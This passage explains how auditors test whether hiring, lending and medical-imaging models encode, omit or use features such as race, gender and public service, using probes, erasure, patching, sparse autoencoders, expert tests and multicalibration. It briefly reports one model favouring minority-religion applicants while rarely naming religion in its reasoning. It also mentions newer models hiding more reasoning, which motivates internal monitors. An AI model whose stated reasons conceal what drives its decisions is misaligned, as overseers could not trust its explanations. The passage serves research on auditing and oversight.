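The edit also changed how selective some models were. In the realistic setting, Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate rose from 53.5% to 67.0%, while Mistral's fell from 39.7% to 32.9%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but this cannot explain the whole increase for Gemma-3 12B. Closing a 12-point gap between two equally large groups moves the overall rate by at most 6 points if the groups' new shared rate lies between their old ones. The edit must also have made the model more lenient, and the study has no measure of candidates' quality, so it is unclear whether the model's decisions got better or worse.

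Larger audits have since found a bias in the same direction, though often a smaller one. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) examined 14 models and reported that those from 2024 or later showed either no significant racial gap or one of 0.37 to 3.01 points in favour of Black candidates. They also favoured women or showed no gender gap, whereas the older GPT-3.5 Turbo had favoured men by 1.92 points. The results from Singapore, where models favoured Chinese and white men, show that this direction does not hold for every group or sign of group membership.

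Editing a model's representations of race and gender also leaves its representations of other attributes unchanged. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) found that 29 language models favoured Black and female candidates but penalised disabled ones. Alignment training had shifted the models' internal representations of disability towards lower odds of hiring, and those of race and gender towards higher odds. Karvonen and Marks did not test disability, so a developer would need to find the direction that represents it and separately check the effect of editing it.

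### When removal helps and when it does harm

Karvonen and Marks compared identical résumés, so any difference between groups was unjustified and removing it was an improvement. Real applicants also differ in relevant ways, so removing group information can help or harm, depending on the labels and what the representation contains.

The opening example shows both effects. The table gives the average error in women's scores minus the average error in men's, measured against true quality. A result of −2 means the system underrates women by 2 points relative to men.

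| Representation | Fair labels | Women's labels 3 points too low |
|---|---|---|
| Public service recorded, gender kept | 0 | −3 |
| Public service recorded, gender field deleted | 0 | −0.12 |
| Public service recorded, gender erased with LEACE | −2 | −2 |
| Public service missing, gender kept | 0 | −3 |
| Public service missing, gender field deleted | −2 | −2 |

Deleting gender works best when the labels are biased and every relevant feature is recorded, in which case it removes almost all of the error. If the labels are fair, deleting gender does no damage as long as those features are recorded. A good rubric is meant to capture them all.

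When public service is missing, deleting gender introduces an error of 2 points if the labels are fair, and reduces the error only from 3 to 2 if they are not. On this measure, deletion helps only if the bias in the labels is larger than the real difference between the groups that the system can no longer account for. Keeping gender also has a drawback, since the system would still score individual candidates by their group's average.

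Erasing every linear trace of gender keeps the bias in the labels out of the scores, which is why the two results in that row are the same. But it also forces men and women to have the same average score, so it underrates women by 2 points relative to men even when public service is recorded. This kind of erasure is therefore safest when the groups do not differ in anything relevant to the decision. A developer with biased labels and an incomplete representation may not be able to tell whether the groups differ in this way.

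## What a probe can and cannot show about a feature

Deleting gender from a representation can help or harm, depending partly on whether the representation encodes features such as public service. The entries in a real embedding aren't labeled with such features, so an auditor has to test for them, usually with a probe.

The auditor first needs representations of people whose record of public service is known. The network that produced the representations stays fixed. On most of these people, the auditor fits a small model, often

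P(public service | R) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·R + b)),

choosing the weights w and the constant b that best reproduce the known answers. The remaining people are used to calculate the AUC. Nobody's documents should appear in both sets, because the probe could then recognise the person instead of the feature.

A probe can also reach an AUC above 0.5 by using a correlated feature. Suppose the representation encodes gender but not public service. In the opening example, 60% of women and 40% of men have done public service, so a probe can reach an AUC of 0.6 by predicting it for every woman and no man. Among women alone, the same probe would have an AUC of 0.5. To check whether a feature is missing, an auditor should therefore repeat the test within each group.

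### When the probe learns the task itself

A powerful probe can compute features that the representation does not make explicit. If a representation stored only the spelling of each applicant's first name, a large probe with enough examples could learn which names usually belong to women. It would then predict gender well, but the link between names and gender would be in the probe.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to detect this. They studied ELMo, an older language model, with probes that sorted words into 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random part of speech and kept it the same in every sentence. "Dog" might always count as an adverb and "quickly" as a noun. ELMo could not have learned these invented categories, so the probe had to memorise them word by word. The difference between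 the two results is the probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real categories | Random categories | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large network learned the random categories nearly as well as the real ones, so its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Comparing selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which layer of a model seems to represent a feature best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26.0).

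*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents control tasks as the way to address this problem, although they have critics. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task gives "love" a single category, whereas in real English it can be a noun or a verb. The best model for a control task just memorises each word's category, which makes the task unlike the real one. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that seemed the least selective by this measure but the most selective in another test. To explain this, the paper questions the assumption that success on a control task comes only from the probe, since a representation that clearly identifies each word also makes the random categories easier to learn.

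Control tasks need some adjustment for audits of people. They work for words because the same words occur in training and testing, but the same applicants rarely appear in both. An auditor could instead assign random labels to first names or universities and check how well the probe reproduces those labels for new applicants.

The control also has to preserve any cues the probe might exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which of a model's internal states would lead to a correct answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by recognising a state's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes at the main layers did better than their controls.

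### When the probe fails

A failed probe may mean that the feature is absent, or that this kind of probe cannot read it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the difference with encrypted messages. In principle, an intercepted message contains all the information in the original, but a reader who cannot break the code learns nothing from it. They therefore define information relative to V, the set of models that a reader can use. For a feature S,

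usable information = H(S) − H(S | R).

H(S) is the lowest average error any model in V can achieve without seeing R, and H(S | R) is the lowest any can achieve with R. The error on one person is −log₂ of the probability that the model gave to the right answer, so both quantities are in bits.

In the earlier example, the representation R is 0 for every man and either 1 or −1 for each woman, with equal numbers of men and women. Without R, the best prediction is a 50% chance that each person is a woman, which gives an average error of 1 bit. A linear model can do no better with R, so it gets 0 bits of usable information about gender. A model that can square R makes no errors, so it gets 1 bit from the same representation.

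An auditor should therefore choose a probe similar to the model that will use the representation. If a linear regression will score the applicants and a linear probe cannot detect public service, the feature is missing for practical purposes. If the developer later replaces the regression with a neural network, that conclusion may no longer hold.

The choice of probe also matters when someone wants to hide a feature. Xu and colleagues trained representations to hide a sensitive attribute from one type of neural network. On three datasets common in fairness research, other types of network usually extracted more information about the attribute than that type did. Results also varied by method in *SHORTKIT-ML*, a toolkit that applies 13 detection methods to embeddings of medical images. In one dataset, an average of 6.3 of the 13 methods detected race among patients with similar diagnoses.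 Three of the methods always reported a signal, so their results added little.

Too little data can also make a probe fail, so rare features are the hardest to declare missing. Xu and colleagues prove that for many kinds of model, the error in estimating usable information shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes about four times as many. The AUC is also uncertain in small samples. In a test of 10 people with the feature and 10 without, a score unrelated to the feature will have an AUC between about 0.24 and 0.76 in 95% of samples. With 1,000 of each, the range is about 0.47 to 0.53.

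### Race in medical images

The best-known dispute about successful probes began when *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) reported that neural networks trained on medical images could predict patients' self-reported race. Radiologists generally believed that nobody could tell a patient's race from an X-ray, but the networks reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

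The researchers could not find out how the networks predicted race. Body mass index alone predicted it with an AUC of 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build gave 0.65. Removing the brightest parts of chest X-rays, which include bone, hardly affected the result. The networks could still predict race from images filtered until radiologists could not tell that they were X-rays. The result does not extend to every kind of scan. In heart ultrasound, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that predictions of race were less accurate, did not transfer well between hospitals and seemed to rely on other differences between the patient groups.

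These networks learned from race labels, so the experiments show that the images contain information about race, but not that a network trained to detect disease uses it. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, tried to address that question more directly. The researchers trained a network to detect disease on chest X-rays, froze it and trained a new final layer to predict race. This probe reached AUCs of 0.80 for Asian patients, 0.84 for white patients and 0.86 for Black patients. The researchers concluded that disease models are likely to learn cues related to race and "incorporate these cues in their decision making".

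Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, disputed that step. They applied the same kind of probe to four networks, using a large public collection of chest X-rays:

| Network that produced the vectors | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Trained to detect disease in all patients | 0.78–0.80 |
| Trained to detect disease in white patients only | 0.77–0.79 |
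| Trained on everyday photographs | 0.77–0.79 |
| Random weights, no training | 0.67–0.75 |

The network trained on photographs was not trained on X-rays, so it could not have learned to use race in diagnosis. The probe still predicted race from its vectors just as well as from those of the disease networks. The probe's success therefore mostly reflects how much information about race remains after almost any network processes the image.

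A probe can detect race in a disease model's representation even if the model doesn't use it, because the model can give no weight to the numbers that reveal race. Glocker and colleagues call a successful probe a necessary but not sufficient condition for use. But success with a linear probe isn't strictly necessary, because a nonlinear disease model could use information that a linear probe cannot detect.

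Glocker and colleagues then looked for signs that the networks used race. A network trained on disease, sex and race together was no better at detecting disease than one trained on disease alone, although race was much easier to read from its vectors (AUC rose by about 0.17). Race and disease mostly varied along different directions in those vectors. When the researchers balanced the test images by race, age and disease rates, the racial differences in errors on healthy X-rays largely disappeared. But the networks remained worse at detecting fluid around the lungs in Black patients, and statistical tests linked race to the networks' output for that condition. The study found no strong evidence that the networks used race, but acknowledged that its methods could miss weak links.

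Later studies have not settled the matter. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) reports that Glocker's group found larger differences between racial groups in the vectors of a general-purpose chest X-ray model than in those of a single-disease model. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* argues that encoding demographic attributes leads to unequal performance. To test this claim, researchers have to change what the model encodes.

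### Removing the feature

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues removed a property from a language model's vectors and observed how the model's predictions changed. If the model relies on the property, the predictions should get worse. In BERT, they found no correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how much the model's task depended on it.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, found a similar mismatch in 230,697 chest X-rays. For each of 24 patient attributes, they subtracted the part of the vectors that a linear model could predict from the attribute. They then retrained a linear classifier for each of ten findings, such as an enlarged heart, and measured the loss in AUC. These are averages over six models:

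| Attribute | AUC of a probe for the attribute | AUC lost on findings after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Black or white race | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Heart failure was the hardest of the three for the probe to read, but it mattered most. How strongly an attribute was statistically associated with a finding explained about half of the variation in the losses, far more than the probe's accuracy did.

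After linear removal, a neural network could still predict sex from the treated vectors with an AUC of 0.97, and race with 0.91. The small losses therefore show only that the findings hardly depended on linear information about sex and race. In a smaller test with nonlinear removal, sex and race again mattered much less than heart failure, but they still had some effect.

A model can also perform unequally across groups even if removing race from its vectors would hardly affect its accuracy. The AUC for findings differed by 0.069 on average between racial groups, at least 30 times the loss from removing race. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026), which covers 117 chest X-ray models, found no significant racial difference in AUC on data from the same hospital, so small groups may have inflated the 0.069 gap. It did find significant differences in false alarms for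 107 of the models when every group had the same decision threshold.

When researchers retrain the classifier after the removal, as Kim and colleagues did, a small loss in performance shows that a new classifier can do the task without the information, but not that the original classifier did not use it. To test the original, they have to leave it unchanged and compare its outputs before and after the removal. They should also remove random directions as a control, since any damage to the vectors can affect the output.

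A large loss is ambiguous too. Glaucoma is more common in older people, and both the disease and ageing change the optic disc at the back of the eye. If removing age makes a model worse at detecting glaucoma, the model may have treated old-looking eyes as diseased, or the removal may have deleted real signs of glaucoma. Sharma's *Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026) distinguishes the two by pairing each patient who has the disease with a healthy patient of similar age, and of the same sex where there are enough patients. Age and sex then no longer predict the diagnosis, so if removing them still causes a loss, the removal must have deleted signs of the disease. Sharma also subtracts the loss caused by removing randomly reassigned ages and sexes.

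Before matching, removing age and sex reduced AUC in all 12 combinations of model and disease, by up to 0.09. After matching, no loss exceeded 0.005, the smallest loss the test could reliably detect. Sharma concludes that the models had used age and sex as shortcuts. The method did detect overlap that Sharma planted in the data, which makes the negative result more convincing. But the dataset with the largest losses had only 79 matched pairs, too few to match on sex as well as age.

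### Swapping the feature

Activation patching replaces part of a model's internal state instead of removing it. To test where a hiring model processes gender, a researcher could:

1. Run the model on two applications that differ only in the candidate's name and pronouns.
2. Copy the vector at one layer and position from the first run into the second.
3. Let the second run continue, and see how far its output moves towards the first.

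Suppose the model gives a woman a 70% chance of an interview and a man 60%. If copying one vector from her run into his raises his chance to 68%, that vector is enough to produce 80% of the difference. This method tests whether a feature affects the output and where in the model it does so.

The copied vector contains everything that differs between the two runs at that point. If the woman's application also mentioned a different university, the effect could come from that. Adding an artificial direction, as in the earlier experiment that made image models answer "female", avoids this problem, but adding a large amount can change the answer even if the direction doesn't normally affect it.

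### Sparse autoencoders and descriptions in words

Probes need labelled examples of the feature. A sparse autoencoder does not. It is a network that learns to rebuild each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

R ≈ c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

The directions d and the constant c are the same for every input, and nearly all the strengths f are zero for any one input. Researchers look at the texts or images for which a given f is large and try to name what those inputs have in common. For example, if one direction responds to mentions of women, an auditor can check how strongly it responds to each application.

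For a feature that an auditor can already name and label, a probe is usually the better choice. Sharma notes that sparse autoencoders have done worse than linear probes on safety tasks, and used them only as an additional diagnostic. Sparse autoencoders were meant to separate the signals in neurons that seemed to respond to several unrelated things, but Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are understandable without them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used single neurons to detect harmful text. These generally did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Sparse autoencoders remain in use, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes work on a new version.

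Newer methods turn internal vectors into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe a vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. The descriptions can mention a user's gender or occupation when the context implies it. The researchers used the method to audit Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and used other methods to check their findings.

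Such checks are necessary because the training rewards accurate reconstruction of the vector, not true descriptions. This could be a particular problem in audits for bias. If a description calls a nurse "she", the vector may contain a female signal, or the model that wrote the description may have added its own stereotype. The vector may also encode gender even if the description leaves it out.

None of these methods gives auditors a complete list of what a model represents. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues) explained that their team at Google DeepMind had moved from trying to reverse-engineer models to solving specific safety problems. Anthropic's team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. It used to aim mainly at a full understanding of models' mechanisms, and now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within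 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so their outputs and written reasoning may reveal fewer problems. This makes it more urgent to develop monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

### What an auditor can conclude

| Result | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|
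| A linear probe reads the feature in new people | A linear model could use the feature, or something that accompanies it |
| The probe works overall but not within each group | It was reading group membership, and the feature may be missing |
| A large probe does almost as well on a control task | The probe may have learned the task itself |
| A linear probe fails despite plenty of data | A linear model cannot use the feature, but a nonlinear one might |
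| A probe fails with few examples | None |
| A probe does equally well on an unrelated network's vectors | The original material contains the information, and the model need not have learned to use it |
| Removing the feature changes the model's output much more than removing random directions | The model uses the feature, or something removed with it |
| Removing the linear trace changes nothing | The model does not depend on that trace, but may use a nonlinear one |
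| Removal reduces accuracy after retraining, but not among matched patients | The lost accuracy came from the association between the attribute and the disease in the data |
| Copying a vector between two otherwise identical applications changes the decision | Information about the altered feature at that point can affect the decision |
| A sparse autoencoder or a description in words suggests the feature | The auditor has a hypothesis to test with a probe or an intervention |

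## Whether an audit can find a missing feature that nobody has named

An auditor can train a probe for public service only after thinking to test for it. Sparse autoencoders and written descriptions don't require the auditor to name a feature first, but they describe what is in the vectors, so they cannot reveal a feature the vectors lack.

Studying the representation more closely doesn't help find a missing feature either. Suppose R contains only a candidate's test result. In one world, half the candidates at every test result have done public service, which makes them 10 points better. In another, public service is irrelevant, but luck makes a random half at every test result 10 points better. R looks the same in both worlds, so any calculation that uses only R gives the same answer. Adding each candidate's true quality to the calculation doesn't help, because the combinations of test result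 and quality are equally common in both worlds.

The two worlds differ only in what the extra 10 points depend on. To tell them apart, an auditor needs a second source of information about the same people, one that varies with public service. The knee pain researchers had such a source because they could compare the standard grade with the original X-rays and with patients' reports of pain. Other possible sources are experts who meet the people, the people themselves, and what happens to them later.

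### Experts who judge the same cases

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, developed a test of whether experts use relevant information that a system's inputs lack. Comparing the experts' accuracy with the system's can give the wrong answer. Suppose an outcome is the sum of a recorded feature X and an unrecorded feature U. An algorithm uses X precisely. A doctor can observe both features but notices only whether each is high or low, and is inconsistent from day to day. The algorithm may predict the outcome better overall, although only the doctor has any information about U.

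The test therefore looks at people who have the same X. If the experts know nothing more than X, their judgements of these people should be unrelated to the outcome. The procedure has four steps:

1. Pair people whose recorded features are identical, or as similar as possible.
2. Count the experts' errors.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. If it lands heads, exchange the two judgements, so that each person gets the one meant for the other. Count the errors again.
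4. Repeat the third step many times. The p-value is the share of these shuffled datasets that have fewer errors than the original, with a coin toss to settle each tie.

Alur and colleagues applied this to 3,617 patients who came to emergency departments with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. Doctors often assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, which uses nine features, including pulse, blood pressure and sex. The researchers treated a doctor's decision to admit a patient as a prediction that the patient would need urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, die within 30 days, or go home and have to return within 30 days.

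They first used 100 pairs of patients with identical values for all nine features. In 94 pairs, swapping the decisions did not change the number of errors, because both patients had the same decision or the same outcome. In five of the other six, the doctors had admitted the patient who turned out to need it and sent the other home. In the sixth, they had done the reverse.

Six coin tosses have 64 equally likely results. Only one of them gives fewer errors than the doctors made, by getting all six pairs right. Another six give the same number of errors, and half of these count towards the p-value. The p-value should therefore be (1 + 3)/64, or about 0.063. The researchers' 1,000 shuffled datasets gave 0.061, which is weak evidence. More pairs made the evidence much stronger:

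| Identical pairs | Exchanges that add errors | Exchanges that remove errors | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 0.061 |
| 250 | 12 | 1 | 0.003 |
| 500 | 21 | 2 | below 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 42 | 2 | below 0.001 |

The doctors could therefore distinguish between some patients who had identical values for the score's nine features. No algorithm that uses only those features could do the same. Yet the doctors' decisions were correct for only 55% of patients, compared with 60% for a rule that admits everyone with a score above 1. The doctors admitted 86% of patients, mostly to avoid sending home anyone in danger.

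The test doesn't identify what the doctors knew. Alur and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have known whether a patient was taking blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. The score doesn't include this information, and it may be missing from the medical record of someone who rarely sees a doctor. An auditor would have to ask the doctors or study the 42 pairs to find out what the doctors knew.

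The test also assumes that the experts' decisions don't affect the outcome. In this study, a patient had to be in hospital to receive the urgent treatment that counted as a bad outcome, so admission could have made that outcome more likely. This problem is reduced because a specialist usually made the decision about treatment, and because patients who went home too early would often have had to return.

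Two applicants almost never have the same thousand numbers in their learned representations. An auditor can instead pair people who received the same score from a particular model. But the experts may then do well by using recorded information that the model handled badly, so a positive result no longer implies that a feature is missing from the record.

### When the experts' knowledge changes a decision

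Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) point out in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* that experts can know more than a model without that knowledge being useful. Suppose a model gives each patient a 40% chance of a disease, and doctors treat anyone whose chance is above 50%. After looking at the scans, a radiologist would raise the chance to 70% for a quarter of the patients and lower it to 30% for the rest. Treating that quarter is right 70% of the time and leaving them untreated is right 30% of the time, so consulting the radiologist leads to one more correct decision for every ten patients. If the treatment were so harmful that doctors used it only above 83%, the radiologist's knowledge would not change any treatment decisions.

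Shah and colleagues compared a chest X-ray model with five radiologists on 500 images. The radiologists' readings improved the model's predictions considerably. But with a threshold of 83%, the estimated value of consulting them was zero in 97% of the cases where they disagreed most with the model. For each radiologist, the study treated the majority opinion of the other four as the correct answer, so any habits that radiologists share would have counted as knowledge.

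An auditor with limited time could therefore start with omissions that affect people near a decision threshold. Other omissions may matter later if a bank or hospital changes its threshold.

### What people say about themselves

The people a system judges may know relevant facts that neither the system nor the experts have. In *Representation Fidelity*, Elstner and Potthast (2026) propose comparing a system's record of a person with a description that the person writes. The description is used only to check the record, not to make the decision. They cite the form used to decide who receives care allowances in Germany as an example of a poor record. It rates people's independence in daily activities on a four-point scale, which doesn't work well for conditions that come and go.

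The two accounts can differ in three ways:

- **The description adds something.** It might mention a subject that the record lacks, or say "nurse" where the record says "skilled employee".
- **The description leaves something out.** This matters less, because the system already has the information.
- **The two disagree.** One might say "5 years" and the other "more than 8 years". Someone then has to find out which is right.

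Additions are the most useful for finding missing features. Elstner and Potthast tried counting them in loan applications, using a well-known dataset of 1,000 bank customers in Germany. The dataset contains no letters from the customers, so six language models each wrote five for every record, producing 30,000 synthetic descriptions.

In one example, the applicant's record lists the loan's purpose as "furniture/equipment" and shows a negative balance. According to the letter, she needs a computer and a filing cabinet for a part-time bookkeeping business, and her account is overdrawn by 175 marks because she paid for a language course. The researchers counted 25 additions in the letter. Twenty were details or subjects that the record lacked, three were more specific versions of recorded features, and two were further mentions of such features.

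Two annotators marked up 47 letters and found an average of 23.65 additions per letter. They often chose the same label for overlapping passages (an F1 score of 0.765) but agreed much less on exactly where a passage began and ended (0.340). The researchers also tried to estimate the number of additions automatically, using the distance between word embeddings of the record and the letter. The best version had a correlation of only 0.48 with the manual count.

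These numbers are weak evidence of what the bank's form omitted. The language models had instructions to invent plausible details, so the count mostly measures how much they invented. It also gives a filing cabinet as much weight as a steady income. Elstner and Potthast acknowledge that no threshold marks a good score, since people can always write more about themselves. They suggest using the count only to compare people or systems.

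Letters from real applicants would be more informative, although applicants have a reason to leave out anything that makes them look bad. Unlike the expert test, these letters can suggest what the missing feature is. If many applicants who had recently changed jobs explained why, a bank could start recording the reason and check whether it predicts repayment.

### Errors that cluster

Later outcomes can also reveal a missing feature. In the opening example, a representation that contains only the test result gives everyone a score of 10A + 5. This underrates every candidate with public service by 5 points and overrates everyone else by 5. The average error at each test result is zero, so checking averages would not reveal the problem. But someone who reads the applications of the most underrated candidates may notice that they all mention public service. Isley and colleagues looked for missing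 rubric criteria in a similar way.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes a case where reading through the errors worked. A radiologist reviewed the mistakes of a network that detected collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Many of the patients it missed had no chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The network's AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain but only 0.77 for those without. The overall AUC was still 0.87 because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test images had a drain.

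The network had probably learned to recognise the drain and had learned less about the lung itself. It was therefore least reliable for untreated patients, whose lives may depend on the diagnosis. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this problem hidden stratification, meaning that the data contain unrecognised groups whose error rates can be much higher than the average.

They also tried to find such groups automatically by clustering the network's vectors for images of collapsed lungs. In a cluster with many errors, 17% of the images showed a drain, compared with 84% in a cluster with few errors. The method was much less useful on X-rays of shoulders, arms and hands, where the clusters with many and few errors contained similar shares of images with metal implants (29% and 26%).

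Researchers now call this kind of automatic search slice discovery. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses an embedding trained on both images and text. It groups similar images on which the model makes similar errors, then finds a phrase whose vector is close to the group's. The researchers tested it on 1,235 combinations of a model and a group on which that model did badly. Domino found the group in 36% of cases, compared with at most 23% for earlier methods, and gave the group exactly the right name in 35% of cases. They had to know the groups in advance to score the method, so these figures may not apply to groups that nobody expects.

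People can also misinterpret the groups. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 people groups of images on which a model had made many errors, asked them to describe where it did badly, and tested the descriptions on other images. The descriptions were right more often for groups from Domino or a similar tool than for a random selection of errors. But a description that fitted more of the images in a group was no more likely to be right, and different people often described the same group differently. A group can also contain several problems. *CB-SLICE* (2026) gives the example of a group of blond men in which a model might do badly on young men and on men with rosy cheeks.

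Clustering a model's vectors is a particularly poor way to find missing features. If the vectors omit a feature, people who differ only in that feature have similar vectors, so no clustering can separate them. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (Halimi, Themyr and Abreu, 2026) points out that training teaches networks to ignore variation that seems irrelevant, which can include the irregularities that cause errors.

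They therefore grouped chest X-rays by frequency profile instead, which measures how much of an image is broad shapes and how much is fine detail. Their network's AUC varied more between these groups than between random groups, in some cases nearly twice as much. AUC was often much lower for images with unusual profiles than for the rest, though it was sometimes higher. Visible or demographic differences did not readily explain these results. An auditor can therefore use this method to find signs of a missing feature, but not to identify the feature.

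### Checking every group that the record can describe

Another approach is to check a model's errors in a very large number of groups. A score is calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the people who receive a score of 30% go on to have the outcome. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) explains why calibration alone is not enough. Suppose that 30% of the people in a poor community would repay a loan, and a bank gives everyone in the community a score of 30%. The score is calibrated for the community but unfair to the members who would almost certainly repay.

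They propose a stricter standard called multicalibration. Someone first specifies a collection of groups, such as all the groups that a short combination of recorded attributes can define. For every group S in the collection and every score v, the score must satisfy

|E[Y | S, score = v] − v| ≤ ε,

where ε is a small tolerance. An algorithm finds a group and score that break this rule, corrects those people's scores and repeats the search until it finds no more violations.

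Suppose members of the community with savings repay 70% of the time. If the record includes savings, the algorithm will find this group and raise its scores. If it doesn't, no group in the collection separates savers from the others, and a score of 30% for everyone can pass the audit. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues compare a score with the best prediction from the information available to the algorithm, so their standard cannot detect when information is missing altogether. It can still help when an embedding has lost something that was in the original file, provided the auditor defines the groups from the file instead of from the vectors.

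In *Multicalibration Boosting*, Ye and Li (2026) simulated data in which two attributes, labelled gender and ethnicity, affected the outcome. When they left both attributes out of the inputs, a linear model's average errors for the groups those attributes defined became larger. An auditor with the same inputs would have had no field that identified those groups.

Choosing the groups is difficult even when the data are available. The number of groups grows exponentially with the number of attributes, and *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) notes that the guarantee covers only groups that someone specified or that the search flagged. In *MCGrad* (2025), Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, who mostly work at Meta, say they think the difficulty of choosing groups is one reason companies have made little use of multicalibration. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) adds that in medical imaging, the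 groups on which models fail do not always match the information developers have about patients.

In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the data to form the groups. Their main method trains a random forest, a large set of decision trees, to predict the outcome. It then groups people whom many of the trees treat alike, so features that help predict the outcome count more than irrelevant ones. The researchers form the groups on one sample and measure the model's errors on another, which reduces the risk of mistaking chance for a pattern. In 15 of 17 simulations where an error affected one demographic group, a version that combined these groups with a simpler set located the error better than the strongest alternative.

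They also tested the artificial version of the data from the health-cost study, after converting the cost-based score into a prediction of chronic illness. They detected no overall error. But the score predicted too little illness in a group of very sick patients that made up a third of the records, and too much in the remaining patients. Black patients were overrepresented in the very sick group, so some of their disadvantage came from an error that affected everyone in that group.

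A gap between Black and white patients also remained within the groups. Such a gap can be a sign of a missing feature, because the score makes different errors for people with similar recorded features. The cost label is a more likely explanation here.

### When the outcome itself is biased

All of these searches measure errors against an outcome, so they depend on choosing the right outcome. Modenesi and colleagues found a problem only because they compared the health-cost score with illness instead of costs.

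In the opening example, the labels are 3 points too low for women. A model that has the test result, public service and gender reproduces those labels exactly, so an auditor would find no errors.

A fair model would look worse because its score, 10A + 10B, is 3 points higher than every woman's label and equal to every man's. If the auditor's groups included women, multicalibration would subtract 3 points from women's scores, adding the bias to a model that had avoided it. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues explicitly set this problem aside because they want to prevent discrimination that arises during learning, not discrimination already in the data.

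The expert test has the same weakness. If the managers who interview applicants also write their performance reviews, a prejudice against women could affect both. The managers' judgements would then predict the reviews even among applicants with identical records, and the test would count the prejudice as expertise.

### Letting a language model suggest the features

Auditors can also ask a language model for features they haven't thought of. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built an automated pipeline that does this for hiring, loans and university admissions:

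1. It sorts the applications into ten clusters and takes three from each. A language model reads these 30 applications and suggests attributes that might affect the decision.
2. For each attribute, a language model writes two versions of an application, one that emphasises the attribute and one that removes or reverses it. Another check rejects attributes whose versions also differ in other ways. This removed 42% of the candidates.
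3. The model under test decides on both versions. The pipeline repeats this with more applications until the evidence is strong enough, an effect looks unlikely, or it runs out of applications.
4. It discards any attribute that the model gives as a reason in more than 30% of the decisions that changed.

The effect size is the difference between the two approval rates. For example, if 60 of 1,000 applicants get a loan only in the first version and 23 only in the second, the effect is 3.7 percentage points. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 favoured applicants from minority religions by this amount, and usually didn't mention religion in its reasoning.

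The researchers tested seven models from 2025. The pipeline found preferences for women and for applicants from ethnic minorities. Karvonen and Marks had found the same preferences, but they had chosen which attributes to test. The pipeline also found influences that earlier studies had not tested. Alibaba's QwQ-32B favoured Spanish speakers by 4 points for a software job that had no language requirement. Google's two Gemma 3 models gave loan applicants who wrote formally or had good English an advantage of 3.3 to 4.8 points. When the researchers secretly instructed a model to be biased, the pipeline detected 85% of the biases.

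Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean any systematic effect on decisions, whether or not it is unfair. Their pipeline tests only the attributes that the language model suggests, so any attribute that neither the auditor nor the model suggests will remain hidden.

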